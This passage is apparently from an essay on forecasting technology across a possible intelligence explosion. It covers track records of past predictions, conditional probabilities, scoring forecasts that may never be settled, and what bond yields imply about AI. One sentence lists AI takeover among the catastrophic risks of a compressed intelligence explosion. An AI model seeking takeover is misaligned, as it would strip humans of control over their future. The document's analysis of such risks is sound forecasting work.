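It is too early to conclude that the scenario was right after all. METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it relied on an index of easily checked tasks that might exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Naam reported in the same month that the length of real tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. Both findings can be true, because AI may be improving quickly at well-defined problems and slowly at the rest of a researcher's job.

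### Hydrogen, fusion and driverless cars

The 2022 tournament also included questions about climate technology, and on these the forecasters were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but they were less accurate on both of these questions. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters did not, but the results would look the same if experts were generally optimistic about their own fields.

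Fusion has a much longer record of missed dates. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference in Geneva, predicted that people would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. When seven partners agreed in 2006 to build the experimental reactor ITER in France, they planned to start it up in 2016. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed starting research in 2034. The National Ignition Facility in California set 2012 as its target date for getting more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel target, and succeeded in December 2022.

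Given this record, if the first fusion plant opens around 2060, as forecast, that will be weak evidence that AI made no difference. Suppose the analyst made the usual mistake of forecasting too early, and fusion would really take until 2080 at the human pace. If AI arrives in 2035 and doubles the speed of all the remaining work, the last 45 years take 22 and a half, and the first plant opens in 2057 or 2058. The forecast would appear almost exactly right, although AI had doubled the pace.

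Driverless cars are a mixed case, because engineers can write the software on a computer but have to show that it works on real roads. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, about three years later than Brin had forecast. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis for the following year. Tesla's first small service began in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

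Kurzweil made predictions about computing, transport and medicine, so his record allows a comparison. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) argues for classifying predictions before judging them, and uses his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) as one of its five case studies. Kurzweil did well on computing. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. His 1999 book correctly predicted that people in 2009 would rely on portable computers with wireless connections, but wrongly predicted that they would dictate most of their text. He did less well on transport and medicine. The book predicted that cars would drive themselves on intelligent long-distance roads by 2009, and that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019, when the world average was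 about 73. Kurzweil could extend decades of measurements for computer chips, but he had no comparable trend for roads or human lifespans. Two of his most famous dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, are still in the future.

AI companies' sales depend on people adopting the technology, but they have grown faster than almost anyone forecast. Epoch's 421 respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Workers used AI for 5.7 per cent of their tasks by the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4 per cent. This kind of adoption may be quick because a company can subscribe to a chatbot in an afternoon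 without building anything or getting a regulator's approval.

AI's wider effects have been slower to appear. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, as he and most forecasters expected. Epoch's respondents thought 2 per cent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

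### Dates for superhuman AI

Good wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine to be built within the twentieth century. Vinge was right to expect no superhuman intelligence before 2005, and the period he gave for its arrival ends in 2030, a little over four years from now. Computers now surpass most or all people at some kinds of mathematics and many games, but no system surpasses humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, the standard Vinge set in 2007.

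History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* quotes Vinge's claim that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, or by 2023. This claim is hard to grade. He was right if the chips of 2023 would have been sufficient with better software, but nobody will know until somebody writes that software. Vinge also gave no probabilities, so when he said he would be "surprised" by a date outside his 25-year window, he could have meant a chance of anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent. Even if superhuman AI arrives in 2029, a single success with a window that wide would show little about his method.

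Critics suspect more generally that people who predict such dates expect the event just in time to benefit from it. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and found that the predicted dates tended to fall around each colleague's seventieth birthday. The writer Kevin Kelly later generalised this as the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that most of the favourable predictions about future technology give dates just within the predictor's lifetime.

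Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), used 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive to test whether forecasters date it to the end of their own lives. If they did, a 60-year-old should expect it about thirty years sooner than a 30-year-old, and age should have a strong negative correlation with the predicted wait. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives the correlation as −0.017, close to zero. The law may still hold for mind-copying, the subject of Maes's list, or for a few individuals. Another effect could also be masking it in the data.

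The same study also found that the most common prediction, whatever the year, was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The middle of Vinge's window was about 25 years away when he wrote. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and many writers have repeated this. However, Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. Experts may therefore know something about the date, though they disagree widely.

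More recent group forecasts have not moved steadily in one direction. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast date for the first "weakly general" AI moved later between 2025 and 2026, while benchmark scores were rising quickly. In July 2026, the forecast was August 2028. The question requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including a conversation with human judges and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the date depends partly on whether anyone runs all of those tests on the same system.

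### Why early arrivals are easier to find

An advance that arrives early settles its forecast at once, but one that is late leaves the forecast open until the date has passed. Suppose forecasters predict a hundred advances for 2030, and half arrive before then and half after. The forecasters are unbiased, but anyone who checks in 2026 will find only early arrivals. The same problem affects Todd's FrontierMath forecast for 2030 and the survey's median of 2054 for a Millennium problem. AI could reach either milestone years before its date, but nobody could have shown by 2026 that either date was too early.

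Forecasts of a quantity on a fixed date avoid the problem, because they can be checked on that date however fast progress has been. Examples include forecasts of the price of hydrogen in 2024 and of the five benchmark scores in the table. Two of the five scores ended well above the forecast, two almost matched it and one fell short. These results suggest early arrival much less strongly than a list of surprising firsts does, although these forecasters already expected very fast progress.

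There were also fewer separate surprises than it appears. Olympiad problems, competition mathematics and FrontierMath all test similar abilities, and scores on all of them rose after developers trained models to reason through problems before answering. A forecaster who missed that one development would have been wrong about every test. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of assuming that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, which newspapers seldom report.

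Lee points out that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while people at work often have to find out what needs doing and may disagree about whether it was done well. Companies can also train a model on thousands of problems like those in a test, using a program to check each answer. Hospitals and fusion laboratories offer far fewer chances to practise, and results take longer to arrive. Rapid gains on benchmarks therefore support earlier dates for mathematics and software, but they are much weaker evidence of when a drug will reach patients or a power plant will open.

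## How to forecast across a possible intelligence explosion

A forecaster who cannot tell whether an intelligence explosion is coming can still estimate the chance of an advance by making two estimates, one assuming an explosion and one assuming none. Each is a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes some other event does or does not happen. The forecaster then averages the two, weighting each by the probability of its assumption.

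### Splitting the probability

Suppose the question is whether some technology will exist by 2040, and an explosion might begin by 2035. If q is the probability of that explosion, then

P(advance by 2040) = q × P(advance, given an explosion by 2035) + (1 − q) × P(advance, given none)

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of an explosion, q, is 0.3, and that the advance has a probability of 0.8 with an explosion and 0.2 without one. The overall probability of the advance is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. A forecaster who ignored the possibility of an explosion would say 0.2, about half as much.

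Someone who thinks the world after an explosion is unknowable can replace the 0.8 with the full range from 0 to 1. The total still lies between 0.14, if the figure is 0, and 0.44, if it is 1. The width of this range always equals q.

| Chance of an explosion by 2035 (q) | Total, with 0.8 after an explosion | Range under complete ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.18 to 0.28 |
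| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.14 to 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.02 to 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 to 1 |

The range widens to cover every possible answer only as q approaches 1, and only then is it right to claim that forecasts are void. Someone who is almost certain of an explosion by 2035, and thinks nothing beyond it is predictable, has good reason to discard a forecast for 2040, but someone who gives the explosion a 30 per cent chance does not.

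Whether the range is narrow enough depends on the decision. Suppose a utility would cancel a planned gas-fired power station only if fusion by 2040 were more likely than not. It would keep the plan at any probability between 0.14 and 0.44, so it can decide without an opinion about superhuman minds. It would need one if its threshold for cancelling were 0.25, which falls inside the range.

The possibility of an explosion matters most for forecasts that something is very unlikely. An advance with a 2 per cent chance without an explosion could have a 31 per cent chance overall if q is 0.3 and an explosion would make the advance certain. Distant forecasts are also affected more, because an explosion has more time to happen. For fusion by 2060, a forecaster might give a 0.3 chance to an explosion by 2035, 0.3 to a later one before 2060, and 0.4 to none. If fusion has a probability of 0.85, 0.7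 and 0.5 in those cases, the total is about 0.67. If the forecaster had no idea how likely fusion would be after either kind of explosion, the total could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

Two mistakes are easy to make with this method. The first is to treat "no explosion by 2035" as "no AI". The 0.2 has to allow for AI that only helps researchers, and for an explosion in 2037. The second is to add an explosion to a published forecast that may already include one, which would count it twice. Comparing the figures sometimes helps to check for this. A 0.3 chance of an explosion, followed by a 0.8 chance of the advance, contributes 0.24, so a forecaster who gives a total of 0.2 cannot have assumed both figures.

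A single date can also hide the difference between the two scenarios. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion, and fusion would arrive between 2038 and 2045 if it happens and between 2070 and 2090 if it doesn't. Any year from 2045 to 2070 is then a correct median, even though fusion would not arrive between those years in either scenario. It would be much more useful to give a date for each scenario, along with the probability of an explosion.

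### Why an explosion would not guarantee the advance

The 0.8 in the example is below 1 partly because some experiments take a fixed time. An explosion could also prevent an advance that AI would be able to make.

An intelligence explosion could end in catastrophe. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years while people think no faster than before. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if the president and his advisers had had only a day to decide, they would have taken a much riskier course. The paper lists AI takeover, new biological weapons and the seizure of power by a small group among the dangers of such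 a period. Any of these could leave nobody able or willing to build a fusion plant.

Governments or companies might hold AI back. In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Altman agreed. Such restraint lowers q if it prevents an explosion, and lowers the 0.8 if it comes afterwards, for example as a ban on letting AI run laboratories.

Whoever controls the best AI might change priorities and use it for something else. A better substitute might also appear. For example, a forecast that surgeons will routinely implant artificial hearts by 2040 would fail if AI found a drug that repaired failing hearts. If each of these four obstacles had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping the advance, together they would lower its probability from 1 to about 0.8, even if slow experiments caused no delay.

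Some forecasts should have a lower probability with an explosion than without one. For example, the chance that the United States will employ more than a million human programmers in 2040 might be 0.7 without an explosion and 0.1 with one. If q, the probability of an explosion, is 0.3, the overall chance is 0.52.

### Conditional forecasts in use

Published forecasts about AI often carry a condition that readers overlook. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100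 that AGI exists. On the condition that this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, and their median date on the same condition was 2047.

"Experts expect AGI in 2050" is therefore a misreading. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, by 2050, and 20 per cent by 2039. The chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2057. (This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different experts.)

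AGI is also not the same as an explosion. A closer estimate of q, the probability of an explosion, comes from the survey's question about AI's impact by 2040, which used a ten-level scale of technological impact devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave an 11 per cent chance that AI would reach the top level, which Silver illustrates with the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave 8.5 per cent. If q were 0.11, an advance with a 0.2 chance of happening without an explosion would have an overall probability between 0.18 and 0.29, whatever effect an explosion had on it.

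Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasts have instead been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Before then its forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for a slowdown. In August 2026 Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance that AI able to replace a company's programmers would exist by January 2030. If there were a 25 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out that date, the overall probability would be 45 per cent. The project has since moved its dates earlier, but the new dates need the same adjustment.

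Others state the condition more openly. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, and how that would affect society, if AI achieved various hypothetical test results. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models the economy up to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. A reader has to give each scenario a probability to combine them into one forecast.

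Metaculus has a standard format for splitting a forecast, called a conditional pair. Forecasters answer the same question twice, once assuming that another event happens and once assuming it doesn't. In one example, forecasters gave a 56 per cent chance that Google's parent company would be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025 if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5 per cent market share by March 2024. Two people can agree on how likely each event is but disagree about whether one affects the other, and the pair shows that disagreement. Metaculus planned about 60 such questions over 14 months for its *Conditional Cup* (2023).

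None of these groups can supply a reliable q. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares AGI forecasts from five kinds of expert and judges none of them especially reliable. All five had moved their dates earlier in recent years. The review concludes that their forecasts neither rule out AGI arriving soon nor show that it will.

### Wording and resolution

Forecasts disagree partly because the questions differ. In July 2026, Metaculus's question about the first general AI system had a median of October 2032, more than four years later than the date for its less demanding question about "weakly general" AI. The median for the more demanding question has also moved in both directions. It was April 2030 in an early 2025 copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and Metaculus reported it as June 2033 in October 2025.

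Every question also needs a rule for deciding when the event has happened. For one of its questions on general AI, Metaculus accepts either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers" that a system meets the criteria. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle it by majority vote. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting what developers will claim and whom the author will choose.

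The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question depends on the opinion of its own panel. An earlier question showed how this can mislead. It asked what share of panellists would eventually choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes, a mistake that *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses, and later corrected its wording. An expert who expected AI to end up on the border between moderate and rapid progress might expect half the panel to choose each. She would then answer 50 per cent for both, even if she was certain about the outcome. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree, but it still requires a panel to exist and vote.

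### Scoring forecasts that nobody may settle

Forecasting sites reward accuracy after they know the answer. Metaculus, for example, divides a tournament's prize money at the end according to how well people forecast. Its general AI question closes in December 2199, so nobody forecasting today can expect a reward for being right about the late dates. An intelligence explosion creates the same problem much sooner, because afterwards the people who run the site might be dead or have lost interest, and money might be worthless.

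This gives forecasters a reason to report the wrong number. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If somebody always settles the question, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, which is 0.38 in the example. If nobody would settle it after an explosion, forecasters receive a score only when there is no explosion, and the chance of the advance is then 0.2. Reporting 0.2 gives an expected score of 0.16 and reporting 0.38 gives 0.19, so a forecaster who ignores the explosion gets a better expected score than one who takes it into account. If somebody would settle the question after half of all explosions, the best report is 0.31, still below the 0.38 they believe.

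Human extinction is the extreme case. A forecaster who gives it a probability of 0 will never be penalized, because nobody would be left to score the forecast if it happened.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have a similar defect. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) note that investors would put no value on payments made after human extinction, and perhaps none on payments in a world where everyone could already consume without limit. They show that comparing the prices of two assets that pay on the same date therefore reveals only investors' beliefs about worlds where money still matters. An example is comparing a contract that pays $1 in 2040 if fusion exists with a bond that pays $1 in 2040 regardless.

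Conditional pairs help a little, since a forecaster can give an event a probability of 0.2 if there is no explosion and 0.8 if there is one. But if the probability of an explosion is 0.3, there is at most a 30 per cent chance that anyone will score the 0.8, so forecasters have little reason to work hard on it. Organisers can instead reward forecasts of earlier signs, such as test results due next year. They can also reward people according to how their answers compare with other people's, as in the Bayesian truth serum, which does not require knowing what happened. This method can encourage honest answers, but it cannot show whether they are correct.

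A bet can also work if the person who expects the explosion gets the money first. Someone who thinks AI will kill everyone by 2035 could take $100 from a sceptic today and promise to repay $200 at the end of 2035 if people are still alive. These terms are equivalent to a loan at about 8 per cent interest a year.

### What interest rates reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, applied this reasoning to the whole bond market. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers have to offer more to attract savings, and interest rates rise. A simple version is the Ramsey rule,

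r = ρ + γ × g

where r is the real interest rate (after inflation), ρ is people's impatience plus their yearly risk of dying, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how much they prefer steady consumption to a rising one. With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 1 and growth of 2 per cent, the rate is 3 per cent. Expected growth of 30 per cent would raise it to 31 per cent, and a 5 per cent yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 8 per cent.

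In their original post, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Halperin still favoured the market's view in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March. The 30-year real rate was then 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thought this was evidence against growth of 10 to 30 per cent in the near future, but said an expectation of 5 per cent growth would be hard to detect from interest rates.

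Real rates have remained high. On 19 November, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds sold at a real yield of 2.903 per cent, the highest at such an auction since July 2002, according to *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026). In May, the Reuters columnist Dolan argued in *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world* that AI was partly responsible for rising yields, because companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres and investors expected higher productivity. He also blamed an oil shock and the inflation it caused, so a high rate is not clear evidence that investors expect an intelligence explosion.

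A moderate interest rate is not clear evidence against an explosion either, if investors think one merely possible. Suppose they give a 10 per cent chance that money will be worthless in ten years, because of extinction or unlimited abundance. A ten-year bond is then worth a tenth less today, which raises its yield by only about one percentage point a year. At 30 per cent, the yield rises by about 3.7 points, so the November yield would imply an underlying real rate slightly below zero. That is low, but ten-year real rates were also negative in 2020 and 2021. Interest rates are more useful for ruling out a near-certain explosion than for telling a q of 0.1 from a q of 0.

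Critics also dispute that expecting transformative AI must raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People have less reason to save if they expect to afford more of today's goods, but they might save more if they expect a treatment that adds thirty healthy years and want to be able to buy it.

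Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca give opposite results for how AI affects interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that households' wealth when the technology arrives determines how much AI labour they control afterwards, and finds that one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent beforehand. In a later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the rate on safe loans falls to near zero even though economic growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent. Households in the later model own different assets, and AI can shift wealth towards owners of risky assets such as shares, while the households whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to consume less.

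Bond yields around the release of new AI models fit the simple argument poorly. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term US yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under the simple argument, these falls would mean that good news about AI progress made investors expect slower consumption growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome.

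*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests another explanation, that AI may make government debt safer by improving public finances, so investors accept a lower yield. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download, and the combined effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Investors do seem to react to AI news, but a fall in yields could mean that they expect either faster or slower growth, so a forecaster cannot tell from it whether to raise or lower q.
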